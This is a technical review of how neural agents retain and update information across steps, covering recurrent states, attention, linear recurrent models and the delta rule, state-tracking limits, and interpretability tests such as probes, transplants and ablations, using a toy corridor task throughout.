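# How learned agents carry information across steps: recurrent state, attention over context and written reasoning

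## What it means for an agent to retain information between steps

A learned agent is a program that chooses its actions with a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. It can be the controller of a simulated robot, or a language model that answers questions or operates a computer. At each step, the agent takes an input (an observation of its surroundings, or a token, which is a word or piece of a word) and produces an output (an action or another token). Its history is everything it has observed and produced so far.

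An agent's current observation often does not contain enough information to choose the right action. For example, a robot that read a label a minute ago and now faces a blank wall needs information from when it read the label. Researchers call this partial observability. Trained agents can cope with it in three ways: they can keep a recurrent state, which is a fixed-size set of numbers updated at every step; use attention to look up vectors stored at earlier positions; or write text and read it later. People tend to say that the agent "remembers" in all three cases, but they can mean several different things by this, and each claim requires different evidence.

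The usual formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process. The environment is in some state s that the agent cannot see. An action a moves it to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent then receives an observation o with probability O(o | s′, a). The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, therefore has to depend on the history. But histories get longer with every step, and most of what is in them is irrelevant. A much smaller object can do the same job. The belief state b is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden facts of the environment, given the history. Bayes' rule produces each belief state from the one before it:

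b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The formula for updating the belief state b uses only the old belief, the last action and the new observation, so an observer who keeps b can discard the history. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, applied this work from operations research to the problem of how an agent should choose its actions. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes the belief state as a "compact, sufficient summary" of what an agent knows. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) points out that computing the belief state exactly is rarely feasible, so in practice agents learn a function of the history to use in its place.

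That learned function can leave out much of the belief state without harm, because the agent may not need all of it to choose its actions. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, trained policies to imitate an expert on a robot-arm task in which an early observation reveals one of up to 512 hidden masses. The mass affects how the arm moves but never which action the expert picks. Identifying one mass among 512 would take nine bits, but the trained policies carried at most 0.04 bit about it while grasping and still succeeded in 91 to 99 per cent of runs.

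### A corridor with a sign

From here on, this report uses a made-up example called the plain corridor. An agent walks down a corridor of ten cells, one cell per step. In the first cell, a sign shows "left" or "right" with equal probability. Cells two to nine show nothing. The tenth cell is a junction, where the agent earns a reward for turning the way the sign pointed. The task closely resembles the T-maze, a test that goes back to Bakker in 2001 and that *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) includes as a classic.

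The switch corridor is harder because some cells between the sign and the junction contain a switch, and each switch reverses the correct direction. If the sign showed "left" and the agent has passed three switches, it must turn right. The agent sees every switch as it passes, but no cell after the first displays the current correct direction. The agent must therefore update information as well as retain it, as it did in the plain corridor. This updating is also called state tracking, which means keeping a variable correct while a sequence of events changes it.

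In both corridors, the belief state about the direction is a pair of probabilities. They start at one half each and become 1 and 0 at the sign. They keep those values in the plain corridor, but swap at every switch in the switch corridor.

A definition from Li and colleagues can be used to work out how much information the agent has to carry. Two histories may share one memory state if they require the same action now and after every continuation that could follow both. In cell five, the right action is to walk forward whatever the sign showed, so the current action requires no memory. But "left" and "right" histories require different actions at the junction, so the agent has to carry one bit until it gets there. If the junction displayed the direction again, the agent would need to carry zero bits in cell five. The switch corridor also requires exactly one bit, but it is harder because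 the agent has to update that bit along the way, and each update depends on the bit's previous value.

No single past observation contains the answer in the switch corridor, unlike in the Endless T-Maze, a similar test that Shchendrigin and colleagues built. The maze is a series of corridors, each beginning with a new sign that cancels the old one, so an agent needs to remember only the most recent sign.

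### Three agents at the junction

The first agent solves the plain corridor with a recurrent state. When the sign appears, the update pushes some of the numbers in the state one way for "left" and the other way for "right". The update then leaves those numbers nearly unchanged through the empty cells. The network computes its action at the junction from the observation "junction" and the current state. Nothing else persists inside the agent, so if the difference between "left" and "right" fades in cell six, the agent can't recover it.

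The attention agent is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It treats each observation as a token and computes a vector for it, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds its result to it. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a shared channel between the network's components. Within a layer, an attention module brings in information from other positions, and a small feedforward network then transforms each position separately. The attention module also stores a key and a value for each position. At the junction, the current position's query matches the key stored at the sign, so the agent can retrieve the direction from the corresponding value without needing information from cells two to nine.

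The writing agent is a language model that generates the words "turn left" after processing the sign. These words become part of its input, which it reads at the junction. Most such models are transformers, so they read the words using attention, but here attention draws on words the model generated instead of vectors left over from processing the sign. If the sign is still in its context, the agent could also look it up directly, and a correct turn would not show which of the two it had used.

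All three agents compute their memories from the same history, including the writing agent, because its own outputs are part of that history. A note saying "turn left" adds no fact about the corridor that the agent had not already observed, but it can add an error. Language models sample their tokens, drawing each one at random from a probability distribution, so the agent may write "turn right" instead, and that error is then part of the information available to it in later steps.

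A model asked to make a choice without writing it down may not store a choice at all. Mozer and colleagues asked a fast version of Google's Gemini 3 to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70, which no number satisfies. The model could have answered consistently without choosing a number, but it would have had to track which numbers its earlier answers left possible.

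One difference between the three agents is when they select information from the history they share. A recurrent network filters information as it arrives, whereas a transformer, as Mozer and colleagues put it, often postpones the selection until it needs the data. Suppose the junction unexpectedly rewarded agents for naming the colour of cell three. The attention agent could still consult its vectors from cell three. The recurrent agent would have only what its training caused it to keep, which probably wouldn't include the colour. The writing agent selects twice, first when it writes notes and again when it reads them.

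How an agent selects information determines what it loses and how much it can keep. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes coverage, which is how much of the past can influence the memory, from addressability, which is whether one particular past item can still be picked out. A fixed-size state can cover the whole walk without keeping any cell as a separate item. A transformer's store of keys and values keeps the cells separate but grows with every token. Written text grows too, and each token holds little information, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000.

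The last difference, and the one that matters in the switch corridor, is whether each update can build on the previous one. The recurrent agent can reverse its stored direction at each switch, any number of times. The writing agent can write "now right" and then "now left", and each new note enters the network at the bottom layer, ready for the next update. In the attention agent, information only moves upwards through the layers. A direction worked out in layer four at one switch is available at the next switch only from layer five on, so a long enough chain of updates runs out of layers. Mozer and colleagues consider this the basic weakness of transformers at state tracking, though they grant that trained models often find shortcuts. The switch corridor allows a shortcut because the order of the switches makes no difference, so the agent can gather them all at the junction and work out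 whether their number is odd.

### What "it remembers" can mean

Saying that an agent in cell five remembers the sign may mean that the direction is recoverable, so an outsider could work it out from everything the agent has stored. It may also mean that the direction is present in the activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs) when the agent decides. The strongest claim is that the decision depends on the direction, so that a different stored direction would have produced a different turn.

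The first two claims are nearly the same for the recurrent agent, because its state is both the store and an input to every decision, but they differ for the attention agent. In cell five, the direction can be recovered from the key and value stored at the sign, while the activations for cell five may not contain it. Even at the junction, the residual stream doesn't contain the direction until the layer that performs the lookup.

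Information can also be available to an agent without affecting what it does. In the number game, Mozer and colleagues tried a version of Gemini 3 that writes out its reasoning. It picked 42 and wrote this down, but when the user guessed 42, it answered "lower", even though the number was in its input. This is a single transcript, and the researchers note that other models may have had training on this game. Shchendrigin and colleagues found something similar across repeated training runs. On a T-maze with a single corridor of five cells, a transformer agent called GTrXL turned correctly about half the time, no better than a network without memory, even though its context was longer than the whole episode. A recurrent agent scored 100 per cent. The researchers suspect that the transformer trained badly because rewards were rare, and it did solve another simple memory task with more frequent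 rewards. Its failure on the T-maze is therefore weak evidence about what attention can store.

An agent that turns correctly at the junction far more often than chance must be using the sign, but its network may not have retained the information. The agent could walk along the left wall after a "left" sign and then turn towards whichever wall is near. Li and colleagues check for this kind of memory in the agent's pose. The T-maze in *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) rules it out by keeping the player in a "limbo" for a delay after the cue, where it cannot move and so its position cannot record the cue.

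### Probes, transplants and ablations

Researchers mostly use three methods to find out what happens inside the network. One is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a variable from a model's activations. For the corridor, they would run the agent through many episodes, record its activations in cell five, label each recording with the direction of the sign, train the classifier on some of the episodes and test it on the rest. High accuracy supports the claim that the direction is recoverable from those activations. If the recordings come from the junction, just before the turn, high accuracy supports the claim that the direction is present at the decision, but it does not show that the turn depends on that information. Belinkov (2021) observed in *Probing Classifiers* that early work largely assumed this dependence.

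A probe can also compute something that the agent never computed. Suppose a powerful classifier receives everything the attention agent has stored in the switch corridor. This includes the sign and all the switches, so the classifier can learn to count the switches and report the current direction, even if the agent never works it out. Barez and colleagues therefore distinguish between a property that a representation encodes and one that is merely computable from it. They recommend simple probes and a control in which the same kind of probe is trained on random labels. The gap between accuracy on the real labels and accuracy on the random ones, called selectivity, indicates how much of the probe's success is due to the activations. Low accuracy is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since the probe may be too simple for the form in which the network stores it.

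A transplant, also known as activation patching, directly tests whether an agent's decision depends on particular activations. The researcher runs one episode with a "left" sign and one with a "right" sign, copies chosen activations from the "right" run into the same place in the "left" run, and lets the network continue. If the agent now turns right, its decision depends on the information in those activations. A common score divides the shift caused by the transplant by the full difference between the two runs, so 1 means the copied activations account for the whole difference and 0 means they had no effect. The researcher has to choose a layer and a position, and a transplant in the wrong place can have no effect even if the agent uses the same information elsewhere in the network.

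Probes and transplants can give conflicting results in both directions. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied both methods to a twelve-layer vision transformer they had trained to count objects in simple images. In the final layers, probes recovered the total count from the vectors at the objects' positions with over 90 per cent accuracy, yet transplanting those vectors had no effect. In the middle layers, probes did much worse at the same positions, yet a transplant there could change the model's answer from one object to two. The study covers a single model, synthetic images and 20 image pairs, and it does not test how information is carried over time. Still, such mismatches are enough to show that a probe's success or failure does not establish whether an agent uses the information.

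Ablation means removing a component, or replacing its activations with zeros or an average, and observing how the behaviour changes. If wiping part of the recurrent state in cell five reduces the agent to chance at the junction, the agent needed that part. The damage might be general, so Barez and colleagues advise comparing it with the effect of removing random components of the same size. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar comparison in a language model judging factual statements. Removing features that mattered both to a probe and to the model's own output flipped the answers much more often than removing the same number of random features or features that mattered only to the probe.

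An ablation that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information in two places. The writing agent may still turn correctly if only its note is deleted, because it can look up the sign, or if only the sign is deleted, because it can use the note. Either result alone would suggest that the deleted text had no role, but the agent falls to chance when both are removed.

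## How a recurrent state is written, kept and overwritten

At every step, a recurrent network computes its new state from its previous state and the new input:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the input at step t, hₜ is the recurrent state after that input, and f is the same learned function at every step. The simplest recurrent networks are bad at keeping the direction through the empty cells of the plain corridor. At each step, they multiply the old state by the same matrix, add a term for the input and squash the result into the range from −1 to 1. They apply this matrix to the stored direction in every cell, even the empty ones. Later designs let the input control how much of the old state is kept.

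### Gates in the LSTM

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, controls its state with gates. A gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step from the new input and its own previous output. Multiplying a signal by a gate value near 0 blocks it, and multiplying by a value near 1 lets it through. In its now standard form, the LSTM carries two lists of numbers from step to step, a cell cₜ and an output hₜ:

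cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

hₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ)

All the multiplications are entry by entry. The forget gate fₜ (a list of numbers, unlike the function f above) sets how much of each old cell value stays. The network computes candidate content gₜ, with entries between −1 and 1, and the input gate iₜ sets how much of it enters the cell. The output gate oₜ sets how much of the cell the rest of the network can read at this step.

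One entry of the cell state cₜ is enough to store the direction in the plain corridor. At the sign, the forget gate closes and clears the entry, the input gate opens, and the candidate is +1 for "left" or −1 for "right". In the corridor's empty cells, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0. The output gate can stay shut until the junction, in which case cₜ holds the direction throughout but hₜ shows it only at the end. Someone who recorded only hₜ in the corridor's fifth cell would then wrongly conclude that the agent had lost the direction.

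A forget gate slightly below 1 shrinks the stored value at every step, and the loss compounds over long stretches. If the gate stays at 0.99 and the network writes nothing new, a stored value of 1 becomes 0.99ⁿ after n steps. That leaves 0.92 after the eight empty cells, 0.366 after 100 steps and about 0.00004 after 1,000. The value halves every 69 steps. To keep half of it for 1,000 steps, the gate would have to be about 0.9993.

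A decayed value keeps its sign, so with exact arithmetic an observer could still tell +0.00004 from −0.00004 and recover the direction. But computers round numbers, and in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. If a later write adds 1 to an entry that holds either value, the sum rounds to 1 and the direction can no longer be recovered from that entry.

The same decay makes long retention hard to learn. Training adjusts what the network writes at the sign in proportion to how much it affects the error at the junction. Along the direct path through the cell, this effect is scaled by the product of all the forget gates in between, so a gate of 0.99 shrinks the training signal to 0.00004 of its original size over 1,000 steps. Mozer and colleagues recall that limitations of this kind of training made recurrent networks less appealing in the 1990s.

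### Attention without the softmax

An LSTM is also slow to train on long sequences. Its gates depend on its previous output through a non-linear function, so the network has to finish one step before it can begin the next. Much recent work therefore uses linear recurrent networks, which Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, write in one general form:

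Hₜ = A(xₜ) Hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ)

A linear recurrent layer updates its state by multiplying it by a and adding b, where a and b can depend on the input but not on the state. Two consecutive updates can therefore be combined into one, since multiplying by a₁ and adding b₁, then multiplying by a₂ and adding b₂, is the same as multiplying by a₂a₁ and adding a₂b₁ + b₂. This lets a computer merge neighbouring steps along the whole sequence at the same time, then merge the results, and so on. The layers between these recurrent layers can still be non-linear. Linear recurrent models include state-space models such as S4 and Mamba, whose updates come from the theory of dynamical systems.

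Another branch of the family, linear attention, comes from transformers. Standard attention at step t compares the current query qₜ with every earlier key kᵢ, takes the exponential of each match, divides by the total so that the weights sum to 1 (together, these two operations are the softmax) and uses the weights to average the values vᵢ. Without the softmax, the weight of each value is simply the match kᵢᵀqₜ, and the query can move outside the sum:

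Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢᵀ qₜ) = (Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ) qₜ = Sₜ qₜ

The bracket no longer contains the query. It is a single matrix S, and each new step adds one term to it:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ

The entry in row a and column b of the matrix vₜkₜᵀ is the a-th number of the value times the b-th number of the key. The network reads the memory S by multiplying it by a query. This rearrangement would fail with the exponential in place, because the exponential of a match does not split into one part that depends only on the key and another that depends only on the query. The Linear Transformer of 2020, which Tan and colleagues treat as the standard version, kept a form of normalisation by transforming queries and keys with a fixed function and carrying a running sum of the transformed keys.

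The matrix has a fixed size. With keys and values of 128 numbers each, it has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries. A transformer that stores the keys and values separately needs 256 numbers per token, so it uses more memory than the matrix from the 65th token on. The matrix saves memory beyond that point, but everything the network has ever added to it shares the same 16,384 numbers.

Plain addition never removes anything, so old content keeps taking up room. Some models therefore multiply the matrix by a decay factor before each write, much as a forget gate does. The factor is either fixed in training or computed from each input. HGRN2, a model in Tan and colleagues' survey, also gives the factor a minimum that rises from layer to layer, so lower layers can update quickly while upper layers retain information longer.

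### The delta rule

Decay weakens everything in the matrix at once. To replace one item and leave the rest, a network can use the delta rule:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ (vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ) kₜᵀ

The product Sₜ₋₁kₜ is what the memory currently returns for the new key kₜ. The rule subtracts this from the new value vₜ and writes only the difference, scaled by a number βₜ that is normally between 0 and 1. If keys have length 1 and βₜ is 1, reading with the same key immediately afterwards returns exactly vₜ. Tan and colleagues show that the update is one step of gradient descent on the squared difference between what the memory returns for kₜ and vₜ, so the matrix is, in this sense, a tiny model that the network trains while it runs.

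A small example shows what this improves and what it doesn't. Let key A be (1, 0) and key B be (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, so they are similar. Starting from an empty matrix, the network stores (1, 0) under A, then (0, 1) under B, and finally replaces the value under A with (−1, 0). The table shows what each memory returns after each write, with βₜ = 1 for the delta rule.

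| After writing | Addition: read A | Addition: read B | Delta rule: read A | Delta rule: read B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) under A | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0) |
| (0, 1) under B | (1, 0.6) | (0.6, 1) | (0.64, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| (−1, 0) under A | (0, 0.6) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−0.98, 0.64) |

With plain addition, the write under B leaks into A, so reading A returns (1, 0.6) instead of the stored (1, 0). Writing (−1, 0) under A then fails to replace the old value, because the two cancel and reading A returns only the leak from B. Reading B at the end returns the correct value, but only because the two opposite writes under A cancel there too.

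The delta rule always returns the newest value exactly, but its writes distort older entries that have similar keys. After the last write, reading with B returns (−0.98, 0.64), much further from (0, 1) than any read with B under addition after its value was stored. Keys at right angles would have avoided all interference, because a write under one doesn't change a read with the other.

Current models often combine the delta rule with decay. Gated DeltaNet multiplies the whole matrix of each attention head (one of several parallel copies within a layer) by a single decay factor. Kimi Delta Attention, or KDA, uses a separate factor for each dimension of the key, so some parts of the matrix can fade quickly while others last. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on one such model, found that replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA improved mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage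 points in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. The developers ran these tests themselves, but the results suggest that finer control over forgetting helps on ordinary tasks. Some newer designs in Tan and colleagues' survey also let the network erase under one key and write under another.

### Reversing a stored value

So far, the agent has only had to keep a value or replace it with one from outside. In the switch corridor, it has to compute the new value from the old one.

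Let the state be a single number s, with +1 for "left" and −1 for "right", and let each cell multiply it:

sₜ = aₜ sₜ₋₁

The multiplier aₜ must be 1 at an empty cell and −1 at a switch. The table follows an agent that has seen "left" and then passes five cells. The last row shows the result if the network can only use multipliers between 0 and 1 and uses 0.5 at each switch.

| | At the sign | Switch | Empty | Switch | Switch | Empty |
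|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct direction | left | right | right | left | right | right |
| s, with −1 at switches | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| s, with 0.5 at switches | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.125 | +0.125 |

No choice of multipliers between 0 and 1 would help, because they can shrink the state or reduce it to zero but can't change its sign.

The network could get around this by counting switches. In the last row, the size of s gives the count, since each switch halves it. The network could also add 1 to a counter at every switch. A later layer could then work out whether the count is odd. This would work well enough in a corridor of ten cells, where there are at most eight switches. But after t steps the count can be as high as t, which takes about log₂(t + 1) bits to store, and as Grazzi and colleagues point out, the later layer would have to learn a function that switches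 between two answers every time the count rises by one. A network that has learned this for counts up to eight may not give the right answer for 30.

*The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) studied what such networks can compute in principle, and Grazzi and colleagues extended one of its results to a wider class. They showed that a linear recurrent network cannot tell odd from even for arbitrarily long sequences if it has a fixed number of layers, stores numbers with a fixed number of bits, and uses only update matrices whose eigenvalues are real and not negative. An eigenvalue of a matrix is the factor by which it stretches a vector that it does not turn. For a single number like aₜ, the eigenvalue is the number itself.

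The idea of the proof can be shown with a state of one number, s, and a corridor full of switches. Every step applies the same update, s → as + b. If a is not negative, s keeps moving in one direction, either settling or growing without limit. At fixed precision, the network eventually cannot detect any change in s, but the correct answer keeps alternating.

Many popular designs fall under this theorem. Mamba's multipliers lie between 0 and 1 by construction. For the delta rule, it helps to rewrite the update:

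Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜkₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜkₜᵀ

I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The matrix in brackets multiplies what the memory holds under kₜ by 1 − βₜ and leaves what it holds under perpendicular keys unchanged. With βₜ between 0 and 1, this factor can't be negative, so Grazzi and colleagues doubled the range of βₜ to between 0 and 2. At βₜ = 1, the network erases what it holds under the key. At βₜ = 2, it subtracts the stored value twice, which leaves the negative of that value, as the switch corridor requires. For Mamba, they extended the range of the multipliers from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 1.

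They trained both versions to tell odd counts from even ones in sequences of 3 to 40 symbols, then tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the change raised Mamba's best score in three runs from 0.000 to 1.000, and that of DeltaNet, a network that uses the delta rule, from 0.017 to 1.000. A transformer scored 0.022. These results closely match the theorem, and the change requires no extra computation.

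The multiplier still has to be close to −1, and the same decay arithmetic applies. If training settles on −0.99, the state after 100 switches has the right sign but only 0.366 of its original size. An LSTM can avoid this loss by closing the forget gate at each switch, opening the input gate and writing the candidate tanh(−3hₜ₋₁), which is the negative of its previous output pushed back towards ±1. If the output gate is open, a cell value that has faded to 0.5 becomes −0.88 at the next switch and +0.97 at the one after. A linear update has no squashing step inside the recurrence, so small errors in the state can accumulate.

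### "The Illusion of State"

The switch corridor is easy in one respect, because only the number of switches matters, not their order. Order does matter if the agent instead watches a row of five cups, one of which hides a ball, and each cell swaps two of them. If the ball starts in position 1, swapping the cups in positions 1 and 2 and then those in positions 2 and 3 moves it to position 3. The same swaps in the opposite order move it to position 2. The full task is to work out the combined effect of a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, which mathematicians call the word problem for the group S₅.

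Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that S4 and Mamba cannot solve this problem for sequences of every length. They showed that both networks can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve, almost entirely in parallel. Earlier work had shown the same for transformers. S4 uses the same update matrix at every step. Mamba's matrix varies with the input but is diagonal, so it multiplies each number in the state separately. In both cases, a shallow circuit can compute the combined effect of many updates without working through them in order. The illusion in the title is that the recurrence seems to require sequential computation.

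The result assumes that the number of layers is fixed, that the number of bits per stored number grows only logarithmically with sequence length, and that the update matrices are constant, diagonal, or diagonal after a fixed change of coordinates. It also assumes that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, a class that contains the S₅ problem. Most researchers believe this, but nobody has proved it. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) reaches the same conclusion while allowing far more bits per number. The assumption about the matrices is more important, because Merrill and colleagues proved that a single layer can solve the S₅ problem if its update matrix can depend freely on the input, or if it applies a non-linear function at each step, as older recurrent networks do.

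Their experiments used sequences from three 60-element groups and measured the fewest layers needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy. An ordinary recurrent network and their version with freely varying matrices each needed one layer at every sequence length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer, both for a group as hard as S₅ and for an easier one in which order still matters. The theorem doesn't explain the result for the easier group, because that problem is within TC⁰. These networks may be unable to express a solution with a fixed number of layers, or training may fail to find one. S4 and Mamba needed no more layers than transformers, and often fewer.

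The word "illusion" refers to a limit on updating the state, not on retaining it. A Mamba layer can carry the sign through the plain corridor, and the proof doesn't rule this out. The theorem doesn't cover the switch corridor, since telling odd from even is within TC⁰ (Merrill and colleagues use a light switch as their example of an easy problem). The original Mamba fails there because of the range of its multipliers, a separate limit that also affects updating rather than retention.

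### Swaps, rotations and uncertain beliefs

Grazzi and colleagues' work is consistent with this result, though it is often taken as a reply to it. Mamba with negative multipliers is still diagonal, so the theorem still applies, and it did poorly in their S₅ experiments with either range. DeltaNet's update matrix is not diagonal. With βₜ = 2 and a key proportional to (1, −1), the matrix I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so multiplying by it exchanges two entries, which corresponds to swapping two cups. When every input was a swap or no change, DeltaNet with the wider range learned the S₅ task fully with one layer. With the original range, five layers barely generalized past the training length.

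But a single update can do only one swap, and rearranging five objects can take four. When each input was an arbitrary rearrangement, every model failed before 30 steps. When each rearrangement was spread over four tokens, a five-layer DeltaNet with the wider range did well up to about 200 tokens, or 50 rearrangements.

The ability also persists when models are trained on ordinary next-token prediction. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 280 million parameters on Python sessions of at most 64 commands that shuffle five variables and occasionally print one. Only DeltaNet with the wider range tracked the variables reliably in longer sessions, and restricting the range in just one particular head impaired its tracking.

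Some updates need more than a swap. Suppose a junction has three exits and each switch moves the correct exit one place clockwise, so that three switches return it to where it started. A natural way to store the correct exit is as a direction on a circle, which each switch turns by 120 degrees. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) produces this rotation with a single KDA update. The delta rule with βₜ = 2 acts as a mirror, and a decay factor of −1 on one coordinate acts as another. Together, the two reflections rotate the state by twice the angle between the mirrors. Gated DeltaNet can't do this in one update because it applies the same decay factor to every coordinate. A single layer of the modified KDA can track the hard group in Merrill and colleagues' experiments. For S₅, the paper proves that one layer is not enough under certain stability conditions, while three layers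 are.

So linear recurrent networks can track state if their updates have the right form. It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary text. At 1.3 billion parameters, the modified KDA performed about as well on language modelling as the standard one. Grazzi and colleagues found that DeltaNet with the wider range predicted code and mathematics better, but their modified models were otherwise comparable to the originals or very slightly worse.

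Negative multipliers don't help when the agent is uncertain about the state. All these tasks let the agent see exactly what happens at each step, so its belief state is always certain. Otherwise, Bayes' rule requires a division to make the probabilities sum to 1, and a linear update cannot divide by something that depends on the state. *Learning State-Tracking from Code* gives an example in which the agent starts with the belief (0, ½, ½) over three possibilities. In each round, half of the remaining probability moves to the first possibility, and then an observation rules that possibility out. The correct belief after every round is (0, ½, ½) again. A linear state that puts off the division holds (0, ¼, ¼) after one round and (0, ⅛, ⅛) after two. After 20 rounds its entries are below one in a million, and eventually they round to zero. An observation that reveals the true state would reset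 the numbers, so the problem is worst during a long run of observations that only partly reveal it. This argument covers two natural ways of storing the belief and leaves open whether training could find a better one.

### How much a fixed state can hold

A recurrent state of d numbers, each with p bits, can take at most 2^(dp) different values, so it holds at most d × p bits, however long the history is. If two histories lead to the same state, the network's later behavior cannot depend on which of them occurred.

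A matrix with 128 × 128 entries at 16 bits each can hold at most 262,144 bits, or 32 kilobytes. At about 17 bits per token, it could not record more than about 16,000 random tokens under any scheme. A model with 36 layers of 32 heads, with one such matrix per head, would carry about 19 million numbers, or 38 megabytes, regardless of how much text it had processed.

These are generous upper limits. A network reads the matrix by multiplying it with a query. This method can recover exact values for at most 128 arbitrary key-value pairs from a matrix with 128 columns. With more pairs, the results contain the kind of interference shown in the two-key example. Limits like these are one reason current models tend to keep some attention layers. Both AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which uses Gated DeltaNet, have three recurrent layers for each attention layer.

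A recurrent network has to select what to store as each input arrives, before it is clear what will be needed later. It can therefore lose useful information even when its state has room for it. If each of the eight middle cells had one of eight colours, recording them all would take 24 bits, but a network whose reward never depended on the colours would probably not keep them.

The order of the inputs therefore matters. If a question comes before a long document, the state already contains the question when the network processes the document, so the gates can let through relevant information and block the rest. If the question comes afterwards, the network can answer it only if the state happens to have kept the relevant facts from the document.

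## Tests of a recurrent state: decoding, transplanting and resetting it

A purely recurrent agent carries only its state from one step to the next, so a researcher who replaces the state replaces the agent's whole memory. This doesn't require knowing where or how the network stores any particular fact. Attention and written reasoning don't allow such a direct test.

A transplant has to replace the whole state. Copying only an LSTM's output would leave the old direction in its cell state. In a linear recurrent model, the transplant has to include the matrix for every head in every layer and, in many such models, a short buffer of the last few inputs. Replacing the state doesn't move the agent, so an agent that records the direction by staying close to one wall may still turn the old way.

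### Four tests in the plain corridor

To find out whether an LSTM agent still has the direction k steps after the sign, researchers could start by training a separate linear probe on the state for each k from 1 to 8. If accuracy stays near 100 per cent up to cell nine, the direction is recoverable at every step. If it drops to 50 per cent in cell six, the agent has either lost the direction or now stores it in a form the probe can't read. As with any probe, neither result shows whether the agent uses the direction.

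Cells two to nine are empty, so a probe in cell five cannot be reading the direction from the current observation. In most environments the source is less certain, because a recurrent state mixes a processed version of the current observation with information kept from earlier steps, and a probe may pick up something that is still in view. Researchers can check for this by training the same kind of probe on the current observation alone.

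Researchers can test whether the agent needs its memory by resetting the recurrent state. They let the agent walk to cell five, overwrite the state with its value at the start of an episode, and let the agent continue. If it still turns correctly, it didn't need the state, and the direction must have reached the junction some other way. If its accuracy falls to chance, the result is harder to interpret. The agent needed something in the state, but this may not have been the direction. The reset also combines the state of a first step with the observation of a fifth, which never happened in training. The way the agent fails can help explain the result. An agent that walks normally to the junction and then turns left half the time has probably lost only the direction, while the reset has disrupted more than that in an agent that stops in cell seven.

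The agents in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) begin each episode with a state vector that they learn along with their other parameters. Resetting such an agent's state to zeros may put it in a state it never had at any step.

A transplant avoids most of this trouble. If the researchers swap the whole states of a "left" run and a "right" run in cell five, each agent continues with a state that the network produced in that cell. If both agents then turn opposite to the signs they saw, the state carries the direction and the turn depends on it. As a control, the researchers can swap states between two "left" runs, which should change nothing.

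The two corridor episodes differ only in the sign, but episodes in a richer environment would differ in many ways, and a transplant moves all of them. If the agent's behaviour then follows the transplanted state, any of those differences could be the cause. The donor and the recipient also need to be in similar situations, because a state taken in cell three and placed in an agent in cell eight might contain the wrong step count.

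To isolate one variable, researchers can edit it. They shift the state along the direction that the probe uses to separate "left" from "right" until the probe reads "right", and leave everything else unchanged. If the agent then turns right, its decision depends on what the probe found. But a network may store several variables in the same numbers. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, and the network reads the turn direction from the first and the distance to the junction from 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. Changing the first number from +1 to −1 reverses the turn, but it also lowers the distance reading by 1.2, so the agent might try to turn too early. An edit can also fail because it is too weak or because the network has a second copy of the variable. So if a transplant changes the turn and an edit does not, the state contains the turn direction, but the probe has not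 captured the form in which the agent uses it.

### Zero states and outdated states

Unfamiliar states also cause practical problems in training. Many reinforcement learning agents save their experience in a replay buffer and later learn from short excerpts. When an excerpt starts in the middle of an episode, the network needs a starting state. Setting it to zeros is convenient, but the agent had a different state at that moment, and the network then has to make predictions without the history that led up to the excerpt. The alternative is to save the state together with the observations. But the network's weights keep changing during training, so by the time it learns from the excerpt, it would compute a different state from the same history.

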